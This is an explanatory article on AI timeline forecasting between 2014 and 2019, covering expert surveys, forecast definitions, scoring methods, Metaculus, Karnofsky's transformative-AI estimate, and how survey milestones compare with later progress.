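# AI forecasting before the scaling era, 2014 to 2019

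## What was being forecast, and who began to forecast it

AI forecasting is the practice of putting dates and probabilities on future advances in artificial intelligence. People have guessed when machines will match humans since the field began, but between 2014 and 2019 a small group of researchers, one philanthropic funder and the volunteers on one website tried to make such forecasts more carefully. They surveyed scientists, gathered data on past technologies, tracked the growth of computing power and scored predictions. They could not extrapolate from the measured laws that guided developers in the scaling era, the period from about 2020 in which progress came largely from training bigger models on more data with more computing power.

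AI was advancing quickly in 2014 because of deep learning. A deep learning system passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through many layers of simple numerical units, each layer transforming the output of the one before. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the system gives good answers on a large set of examples. Technology companies were also investing in AI. Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind for $500 million, and Facebook and Baidu had started AI laboratories, as Karnofsky noted in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

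In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far exceed human ability in nearly every domain and the dangers they might bring. Little had been written about when such machines might arrive. Some people expected them within decades and others treated the subject as science fiction, so Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, set out to learn what experts thought. They told the people they invited to take part that the results would go into Bostrom's book. AI Impacts, a research project that also began in 2014, described public discussion of these issues as "highly fragmented and of limited credibility".

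### Four targets

A forecast date for "advanced AI" means little until forecasters define the term. The forecasts from 2014 to 2019 had four main targets, two of which share a name.

Müller and Bostrom gave a brief questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a system able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", as quoted by Karnofsky. This bar is lower than it first sounds, because a system could meet it even if there were many professions it couldn't do, it would only have to match a typical person rather than an expert, and the definition sets no limit on cost.

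In 2016 Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, surveyed machine learning researchers. They kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore aspects of a task where being human is itself the advantage. The 2012–13 and 2016 dates are therefore forecasts of different things. The team published its main results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

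The 2016 team also asked about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in several ways because the wording of a single question might bias the answers. One way was a series of questions about particular occupations that ended with all of them. Respondents' dates for full automation and for the 2016 version of HLMI were many decades apart, even though the two are nearly the same by definition. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would almost certainly beat them at every occupation.

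Holden Karnofsky, of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted a target defined by consequences, because a funder cares how many people a technology affects and how deeply. Transformative AI, in Karnofsky's rough definition, is AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition counts AI as transformative if it meets any one of three conditions:

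- AI systems could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology that ultimately gets the main credit for such a transition.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

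Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other and that both leave much to individual judgment. HLMI in the 2012–13 sense would probably meet the second condition. But an AI that meets that condition need not be HLMI, since it could transform the world through a few domains while remaining useless in the rest.

An AI might do excellent scientific research but be unable to fold laundry. *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*, from AI Impacts, includes folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. If no other machine can do this either, HLMI in the 2016 sense has not arrived, because that definition covers every task. Full automation of labour has not arrived either, because people fold laundry for a living. The AI might qualify as HLMI in the 2012–13 sense, but only if it could also do most other professions, and a system too clumsy for laundry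 would presumably struggle with nursing, cooking and roofing. Whether such professions outnumber desk jobs depends on how one counts professions, which the definition does not specify.

Transformative AI is the target this system could most plausibly meet, through the first condition, but there are two obstacles. A scientist's necessary functions often include laboratory work, so an AI without hands would need either a field where experiments run on computers or robots to do the physical work. The resulting technology would also have to be credited with a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution, which nobody could confirm until long afterwards.

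### Reading a probability forecast

Müller and Bostrom asked each expert for the years by which HLMI had a 10 percent, a 50 percent and a 90 percent chance of existing. An expert who answers 2025, 2045 and 2090 thinks there is one chance in ten that HLMI will exist by 2025, even odds by 2045, and one chance in ten that it still won't exist in 2090. The forecast consists of all three dates, not just the 50 percent one. If 2025 arrived without HLMI, that would not discredit the forecast, since the expert gave that outcome a 90 percent chance. A wide gap between the first and last dates means the expert is very uncertain, which is often justified.

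For questions of this kind, forecasters are given a probability and name the year by which the event reaches it. For a fixed-year question, they instead estimate the chance that the event happens by a given year, such as 2036. Karnofsky's forecast of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years takes this second form.

Combining many people's answers also requires choosing between the median and the mean. Suppose five researchers give 50 percent dates of 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and 2500. The median, or middle answer, is 2040, but the mean is 2133 because of the one distant guess. A mean also has to leave out anyone who answers "never", while a median can count that answer as later than any date. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, Karnofsky reports that the group of leading researchers had a median 10 percent date of 2024 and a mean of 2034.

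Probabilities are harder to judge than plain predictions. In *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2016) distinguished between resolution and calibration. Resolution is how close a forecast comes to 0 or 100 percent. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 80 percent happen about eight times in ten. Saying 50 percent for a fair coin shows perfect calibration and very low resolution. People who felt certain of winning a $1.5 billion lottery had high resolution and terrible calibration. Aguirre cared most about calibration, because a decision-maker can use well-calibrated probabilities to weigh costs and benefits even when their resolution is low, but cannot do so when an expert will only repeat that a catastrophe is not "very likely".

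The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives 90 percent to each of two events:

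- The first event happens: $(0.9 - 1)^2 = 0.01$.
- The second does not: $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$.

The average is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50 percent. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. Brier scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, bring the score close to zero. AI timelines present a more basic difficulty. HLMI will arrive at most once, so nobody can build up a record of forecasting it, and any evidence of skill has to come from more modest questions about the nearer future.

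### AI Impacts

AI Impacts began with the method of breaking a large question into smaller ones, though the project was not originally about AI. In early 2014 Katja Grace was a research assistant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Paul Christiano was a doctoral student in computer science at UC Berkeley. Both were interested in how philanthropists should choose between causes. In an email exchange that March, which they published as *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research* (2014), Christiano argued for taking small questions about particular causes and doing a solid job of gathering the evidence and expert opinion on each.

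They tried an experiment along these lines, assessing causes through structured arguments and repeated rounds of discussion. According to AI Impacts, they turned to the subject of AI because they realised how little anyone had researched or documented the considerations, although many decisions, including their own, depended on them. They also dropped the structured arguments as too fragile (presumably because one disputed premise can undermine every conclusion that depends on it) and built a looser "knowledge web" of linked pages. MIRI then used a targeted donation to move the material to a sturdier site. MIRI's *An improved "AI Impacts" website* (2015) announced the move that January.

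In *The AI Impacts Blog*, Grace (2015) gave two premises for the work. The details of AI's arrival matter, because having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy, and existing data can improve guesses about those details. Grace and Christiano broke large questions into smaller ones. They started with whether AI will pass human level in a sudden spurt, then asked whether AI software often improves in spurts, when any technology does, and why nuclear weapons were such a jump in the power of explosives. Each question got a short page, which they planned to keep revising as evidence and objections came in. Grace called the result something like a brief encyclopedia. AI Impacts' *Sitemap* for 2015 lists posts on topics as narrow as penicillin and syphilis, and the price of hardware equivalent to a human brain.

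A question about explosives can be answered, but applying the answer to AI is less certain, because someone still has to judge how far the history of explosives bears on software, and data cannot settle that. The project also had very few staff. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported grants of $8,700 from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. Together they paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over. By the spring of 2016, the backers of the new laboratory OpenAI had committed $1 billion to building AI.

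### Metaculus

Aguirre had helped to found the Future of Life Institute, and one of its core questions was how technologies such as AI would unfold. He told the physics blogger Bee (2016) that the institute could have hired researchers to forecast this, but he preferred to try a platform that gathered predictions from anyone willing to make them. He also wanted to use the platform to judge which risky scientific projects deserved funding. He launched Metaculus with the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright in November 2015, according to EA Forum's *Metaculus*.

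Aguirre took encouragement from the Good Judgment Project, part of a forecasting programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project's data indicated that people can learn and keep the skill of forecasting, and that combined forecasts can be well calibrated even on complex geopolitical events. It was unclear, and largely still is, whether the same skill extends to technologies decades away.

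Metaculus users state a probability directly instead of betting. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the probability. When Metaculus launched, every question had a yes-or-no answer, users chose a figure from 1 to 99 percent, and the site published the plain median. Each user's points depended on their own forecast, the community's forecast and the outcome. Users earned no money from the points, only a public track record.

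Metaculus' *FAQ* now describes a median of each user's latest forecast, with newer forecasts given more weight. Users can now spread probability over a range of dates or quantities, and the site scores them against both an impartial baseline and the other participants. For years it also calculated a second aggregate that gave more weight to users with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, this aggregate was barely more accurate than the community median, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108.

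The site had about 1,300 participants by mid-2016, and early results on calibration were encouraging. Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* reported on a review of more than 2,000 predictions, in which events that users gave an 80 percent chance happened about eight times in ten.

One of the first AI questions, Adrian's *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015), concerned the board game Go. It opened on 22 December 2015 and drew 131 forecasters, whose combined forecast was 90 percent, and the answer was yes. On 27 January 2016, while the question was still open, DeepMind announced that its program had already defeated a world-class player, as Brueck (2016) reported in *Fortune*. The 90 percent partly reflects this news, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks.

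A more ambitious question, Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016), followed on 1 December 2016. According to Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a prediction-market version of the question, three expert interviewers test for parity by spending two hours putting identical exam questions to a machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The interviewers design the questions to favour the humans. An AI that could not fold laundry might pass easily, so the forecast, which stood at 96 percent in November 2025, concerns a much lower standard than HLMI in the 2016 sense.

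In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a large set of AI forecasts from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined how accurate they were. The 111 questions had horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The questions covered the best scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of performance), computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. These are proxies for AI progress, some of them loose. Prieto pointed out that the list of the world's top supercomputers, one of the hardware measures, mostly reflects machines that run numerical simulations.

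Because the answers were quantities, Prieto used a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. The score is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the true value, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the whole permitted range scores zero. The average was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus, and about 70 percent of the forecasts scored above zero. Prieto concluded that Metaculus narrowly beat chance. The questions may have been harder than usual, or forecasters may have put less effort into them despite the prizes. Accuracy did not fall with longer horizons or improve with more forecasters, although every question had at least 25 forecasters.

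Overall, the forecasts were not biased towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in research papers. When they overestimated, they tended to miss by a wide margin. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th percentiles, whereas with calibrated forecasts it would fall between them four times as often as below the 10th.

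Metaculus ran a separate series of questions in late 2019 and early 2020 for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts, and their forecasts scored better. The average score was 1.766 on the 11 resolved questions that asked for a quantity. Because the questions were different and few, the gap is only weak evidence that the choice of forecasters matters more than their number.

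## What AI researchers predicted in the surveys of 2012–13 and 2016

AI researchers were asked in two surveys when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The headline answer was 2040 in the 2012–13 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey. The 2016 team also asked the same thing in several ways and got very different answers, which unintentionally tested how much the forecasts depended on the way the question was asked.

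### Four groups of experts

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, of whom 170 (31 percent) replied. The table gives the median year by which each group thought HLMI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI: a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI: two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
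| EETN: the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100: the most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom recruited the first two groups, PT-AI and AGI, at conferences they organised or hosted, and these groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies. Most of the PT-AI participants were theorists, often critical of large claims about AI, while the AGI participants were committed to building general intelligence. The AGI group was the largest of the four, and its date of 2040 is also the overall median. The other three groups all gave 2048 or 2050. The TOP100 group is closest to what most readers would call "leading experts", but its dates of 2024, 2050 and 2070 come from 29 people.

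Some sceptics refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research who had given a keynote at the PT-AI conference, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". If others stayed away for the same reason, the survey's dates are too early. To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from PT-AI and TOP100 and pressed them by personal email. Of the three who answered, the two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents favoured later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was too small to be confident. It was also the wrong sample for detecting this bias, since anyone who shared Dreyfus's view would probably have been among the 25 who still didn't answer.

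The questionnaire began by asking respondents to tick the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 percent. Only 39.6 percent chose artificial neural networks, 37.3 percent faster computing hardware and 35.5 percent large datasets. Progress in the scaling era came roughly from combining those three, and no more than about a third of respondents can have ticked all of them. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one respondent complained that the list should have offered machine learning in general instead of neural networks. That option might have drawn more ticks, but the figures for hardware and data would still be low. Most of these experts did not foresee how AI would develop, which is a reason to doubt that they had a sound basis for their predicted dates.

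### The 2016 survey

Katja Grace's team avoided the problem of recruiting at its own events by writing to researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the main venues for machine learning research. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 replied (21 percent). The invitation did not reveal the survey's topic, and the team paid respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that those who replied had, on average, fewer citations and fewer years in the field than those who did not. Neither characteristic predicted a respondent's date for HLMI, so these differences probably did not bias the results much.

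Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10 percent chance within 15 years, 50 percent within 40 and 90 percent within 100. The team turned each person's points into a continuous curve, using the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100 percent. Two numbers, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$, fix each curve. For respondent $i$ the team chose the values that minimise

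$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(G(t_{ij};k_i,\theta_i)-p_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the respondent attached to a point $t_{ij}$ years ahead, and $G$ is the height of the curve there. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ respondents:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}G(t;k_i,\theta_i)$$

The headline date is the year in which $F$ reaches 50 percent. This procedure averages probabilities, not dates. If three people's curves are at 90, 40 and 5 percent in some year, the aggregate for that year is 45 percent. Someone who expects HLMI in the year 3000 slightly lowers the aggregate in every year of this century, but cannot make the headline date centuries later.

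In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested these choices on data from a later wave of the survey. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses one of a respondent's three points, sometimes badly. Replacing it with a curve that passes through all three barely changed the aggregate. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean changed it a lot, and there is no agreed reason to prefer either.

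In aggregate, the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 9 years and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by 2061. They gave a 50 percent chance of full automation of labour within 122 years.

The aggregate forecast for HLMI was 30 years among respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia and 74 years among those who had done so in North America. All of them published at the same conferences and could read the same papers, so technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the 44-year gap. Few seem to have known how much they disagreed. According to AI Impacts, more than half guessed that their own view differed "not much" from the typical researcher's.

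### The same question, different answers

The team assigned question wordings at random, so differences between the groups come from the questions, not the people. The table below shows the median answers before any curve fitting.

| | Years until 10% | Years until 50% | Years until 90% | Chance within 20 years | Chance at the longest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 10% | 30% (40 years) |
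| Full automation of labour | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0.01% | 3% (50 years) |

In the HLMI row, people who named the year for a 50 percent chance said 40 years, while people who estimated the chance of HLMI within 40 years said 30 percent. If the two groups had been consistent, the second would have said 50 percent. Many narrower questions produced the same mismatch. The median year for an even chance of AI composing a Top 40 song was 10 years away, yet the median chance of it within 10 years was 27.5 percent. The team knew of no good evidence on which form of question yields more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

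The contradiction between the rows is worse. Because occupations consist of tasks, full automation must come no later than HLMI. Respondents put it decades later, and they gave HLMI a thousand times the chance of full automation at 20 years. They even expected the automation of one occupation, AI researcher, to take 50 years, ten years longer than they expected machines to take to surpass humans at everything.

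The preceding questions may have caused this gap. Respondents who gave dates for full automation had first given dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. No such questions preceded the HLMI question. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without serious disruption. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), found a similar gap in later waves and wrote that they did not know why.

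### Are the dates worth anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the gap showed that respondents had no forecast to give. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argued against waiting for a clear sign before working on AI safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when it rings because they know nobody will think them foolish. Yudkowsky thought that no event would serve as such an alarm for human-level AI, and that experts would keep saying it was decades away until shortly before it arrived.

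Yudkowsky argues partly from history. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later he helped to build the first aeroplane. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Not knowing how to do something feels much the same two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before, so the feeling is little help in predicting the date. Yudkowsky chose these cases for their irony. He grants that experts have sometimes said "fifty years" and been right, but he does not count those cases.

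At a conference where prominent researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He argued that people with a working model of progress would have had such predictions ready. He described the survey's contradictory dates as "what happens when you ask people to produce an estimate they can't estimate", and they also sense which answer sounds respectable.

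The second half of that diagnosis is less certain than the first. A reader of the essay suggested that respondents who had just given dates for four or five occupations felt obliged to give each harder one a later date, which would make the final date later even without social pressure. Even so, the 122 years would not be a belief that respondents held when they opened the survey, because the figure would depend on which questions came before it.

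Grace's team had already acknowledged that experts in politics had forecast worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but gave two reasons for optimism about AI forecasts. First, although individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, long-term progress in computer hardware, solar energy and several areas of AI had been quite regular, and experts could draw on those trends. Second, the average of many people's forecasts tends to be more accurate than the forecast of a person picked at random.

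Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it cannot remove an error that one wording produces in most respondents. The figures of 45 and 122 years are already averages, so a larger sample would only have measured the contradiction more precisely. Grace (2025), in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, lists inconsistency among the survey's most serious limitations and says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends the survey by arguing that governments bet on some guess about AI whether they admit it or not, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

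That is a reasonable argument for running the survey, but a weak one for quoting 2061. The answers to every wording of the question support a vaguer claim, that the typical machine learning researcher in 2016 thought human-level AI was more likely than not to be decades away.

### The 32 milestones

The survey also included 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and the predicted dates for some of these have passed. Each respondent estimated when four of the milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve the milestone within a year if it chose to.

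Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked all 32 milestones in February 2023, using the simple medians from respondents who had named years for given probabilities. Levermore judged that AI had reached 10 of them, while the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. The verdicts involved some judgment, and Levermore's 90 percent interval for the true count was 7 to 15. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better). It would have been 0.27 if the researchers had expected every milestone to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected correspondingly earlier dates.

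So the researchers judged the overall pace well, but they were much worse at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who gave every milestone the same 28 percent chance (9 in 32) would have scored about 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' score. This is partly because Levermore's method rounded most forecasts down to the nearest stated probability. The researchers' ordering was still better than a random one, since Levermore got a worse score, 0.31, when he shuffled their dates among the milestones once at random. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

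Four milestones show that pattern is more pronounced by late 2026. The dates below come from the published paper's aggregate curves, not the simple medians that Levermore scored.

**Mathematical research** had an aggregate median of 43.4 years, or late 2059. To meet the milestone, a system must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that the top journals of 2016 would have published, and must also generate those theorems. AI met the proving requirement more than thirty years early. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. An internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* Two days later came six papers in which an internal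 OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). With two such results in a week, it is hard to deny that AI proves such theorems "routinely", and the first result seems to satisfy "autonomously" too. Mathematicians had posed both questions long before, so these results don't show that AI can generate the theorems, though a leading laboratory could probably meet that requirement as well, given how loosely the survey defined "feasible".

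The aggregate median forecast for **the Putnam competition**, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, was 33.8 years, or 2050. The milestone requires AI to perform as well as the best human entrants. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (DeepSeek, 2025) reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best human scored 90. The model attempted the problems after the contest and used a lot of computing power, but the milestone sets no limit on time or cost. AI therefore reached it about 24 years earlier than the median forecast.

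**Laundry folding** had an aggregate median forecast of 5.6 years, or roughly the start of 2022. The milestone requires a robot to fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Levermore judged in February 2023 that no robot could, so the forecast was too early by at least a year. Companies have since shown robots folding clothes, but a video of a robot folding a shirt is not enough to confirm the milestone. It remains unconfirmed without a timed comparison with shop staff that also judges the quality of the folding.

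**The 5-kilometre race** had an aggregate median forecast of 11.8 years, or early 2028. The milestone requires a bipedal robot to beat the fastest human runners through city streets. In April 2026 a humanoid robot called Lightning, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026) reported that it steered itself, which the milestone doesn't require. At Lightning's average pace, 5 kilometres takes just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has run the distance. The milestone hasn't literally been met, because the race was over a different distance and the robots ran separately from the human runners, according to WDEF's *Humanoid robot beats human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026). But Lightning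 showed the ability the milestone was meant to test about two years earlier than the median forecast.

The researchers expected robots to fold laundry six years before they could outrun people, and nearly four decades before AI could do publishable mathematics. Running proved easier for robots than folding laundry. Popa (2026) reported in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that roboticists called sprinting the easy part when another humanoid beat Bolt's 100-metre time in August 2026. The respondents were experts in machine learning, but they were most wrong about mathematics, which doesn't require a body.

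The aggregate date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060, but it fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues also report that the date for full automation moved from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116, and that researchers gave later dates than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 narrow tasks compared.

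## Karnofsky's 10 percent estimate and the growth of training compute

Holden Karnofsky put little weight on surveys even before the 2016 survey showed how much the answers depend on the wording. As a funder, he had to decide how much attention the risks of advanced AI deserved. He based his decision on an estimate, published in May 2016, of at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) would arrive within 20 years. The estimate came mainly from long conversations with a few researchers. Two years later OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, a measured trend in the computing power that developers used to train AI.

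### How Karnofsky reached 10 percent

Karnofsky began with surveys and trends. He considered the 29 leading researchers in the 2012–13 survey the best available sample, and the date by which they gave a 10 percent chance fell within his 20-year window. But he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. Their dates might be too early because enthusiasts are more likely to answer surveys about AI, or too late if respondents projected past progress forward and ignored the money and people then pouring into the field.

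Trends gave Karnofsky even less to go on. The usual method was to estimate how much computing the human brain does, then work out when a computer that powerful would become affordable. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed these attempts in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015). He pointed out that estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and that people who allowed extra time for writing the software seemed to pick the amount by gut feeling. Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain long before, yet nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own energy and built a home with others. His own 70 percent interval for the arrival of HLMI, defined roughly as in 2012–13, was 10 to 120 years. He added that if he forgot this answer and someone asked him again, he might well say 15 to 90.

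Karnofsky's main argument was about how many separate advances transformative AI would need. Many people he spoke to assumed a very large number, because reading scientific papers, designing experiments and handling objects might each require a different kind of algorithm. Others thought the brain reuses a few algorithms for nearly everything, in which case a few general methods could bring rapid progress across most intellectual work. He thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view, but that deep learning had recently strengthened the case for general methods. In the main image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1 percent. Speech recognition improved almost as quickly, and one system learned to play many Atari games at about human level without separate tuning for each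 game. Karnofsky saw a "live possibility" that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough for transformative AI.

To judge how likely that was, he turned to Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three machine learning researchers early in their careers. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) They were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Three more young researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices. The list did not look especially long, several problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps, some of them sure to be delayed by slow experiments and regulation.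 Together, the researchers' estimates suggested a 10 percent or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

He thought the field might stall on problems such as unsupervised learning, which means learning from unlabelled data. Language models later made much of their progress this way, by learning to predict the next word of ordinary text. The researchers were right that the problem was important, but it turned out to be easier than they feared.

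### Two levels of confidence

Karnofsky was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1 percent or more. He called the 10 percent figure moderately robust and the 1 percent figure highly robust. The more robust an estimate is, the less further evidence would change it. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50 percent, but ten tails in a row should change the second person's estimate much more.

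The estimate affected how Open Philanthropy ranked AI against other causes. The organization looked for unlikely projects with very large payoffs, an approach it called hits-based giving, so a 10 percent chance of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution was more than enough to justify grants. Karnofsky wrote that without this view AI risk would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. He had also considered cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing and advances in biology. Apart from pandemics, few of the alternatives seemed much more likely than transformative AI to change the world within 20 years. AI was also unusual because it had progressed quickly in recent years and he could name no obstacle to it.

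### The objections

Nobody else could check the central evidence, a weakness Karnofsky acknowledged. The conversations were undocumented and the list of open problems was unpublished, so he did not expect to convince readers. To be convinced, they would have to become experts or build their own relationships with experts they trusted.

Karnofsky's advisers were also close friends, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. He said these friendships gave him access to unusually detailed discussions, and that few experts would take on slow, speculative work that was unlikely to advance their careers. He found few signs that his conclusions were "clearly unreasonable" when he discussed them with many other researchers. This was a weak test, because a researcher who would have said 2 percent might not call 10 percent clearly unreasonable, especially in a short conversation.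 People willing to spend months on the question were also probably more inclined than their colleagues to think transformative AI was near.

A third objection is that the argument resembles Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action on a far-fetched claim because the stakes are enormous and nobody can prove that its probability is tiny. Karnofsky had criticised such arguments before, including ones about AI. He answered that his estimate would have been lower if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had been more pessimistic. He also gave 5 percent or less to other ambitious predictions, such as stem-cell meat competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, so he did not give 10 percent to everything he was unsure about. But he also wrote that he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10 percent, which comes close to the reasoning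 he rejected. Failing to find an obstacle is stronger evidence when people have searched hard for one, and readers had to take his word for how hard they had searched.

Some critics pointed to past false alarms. For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and placed the peak of over-optimism between 1956 and 1973. Some of the predictions were as bold as their reputation suggests. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for such a machine to about 1994.

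People have exaggerated other predictions in retelling them. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep their advantage in some manual jobs and in face-to-face services. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and the article made at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 percent expected human-level systems within 20 years, and 42 percent expected them to take more than 50.

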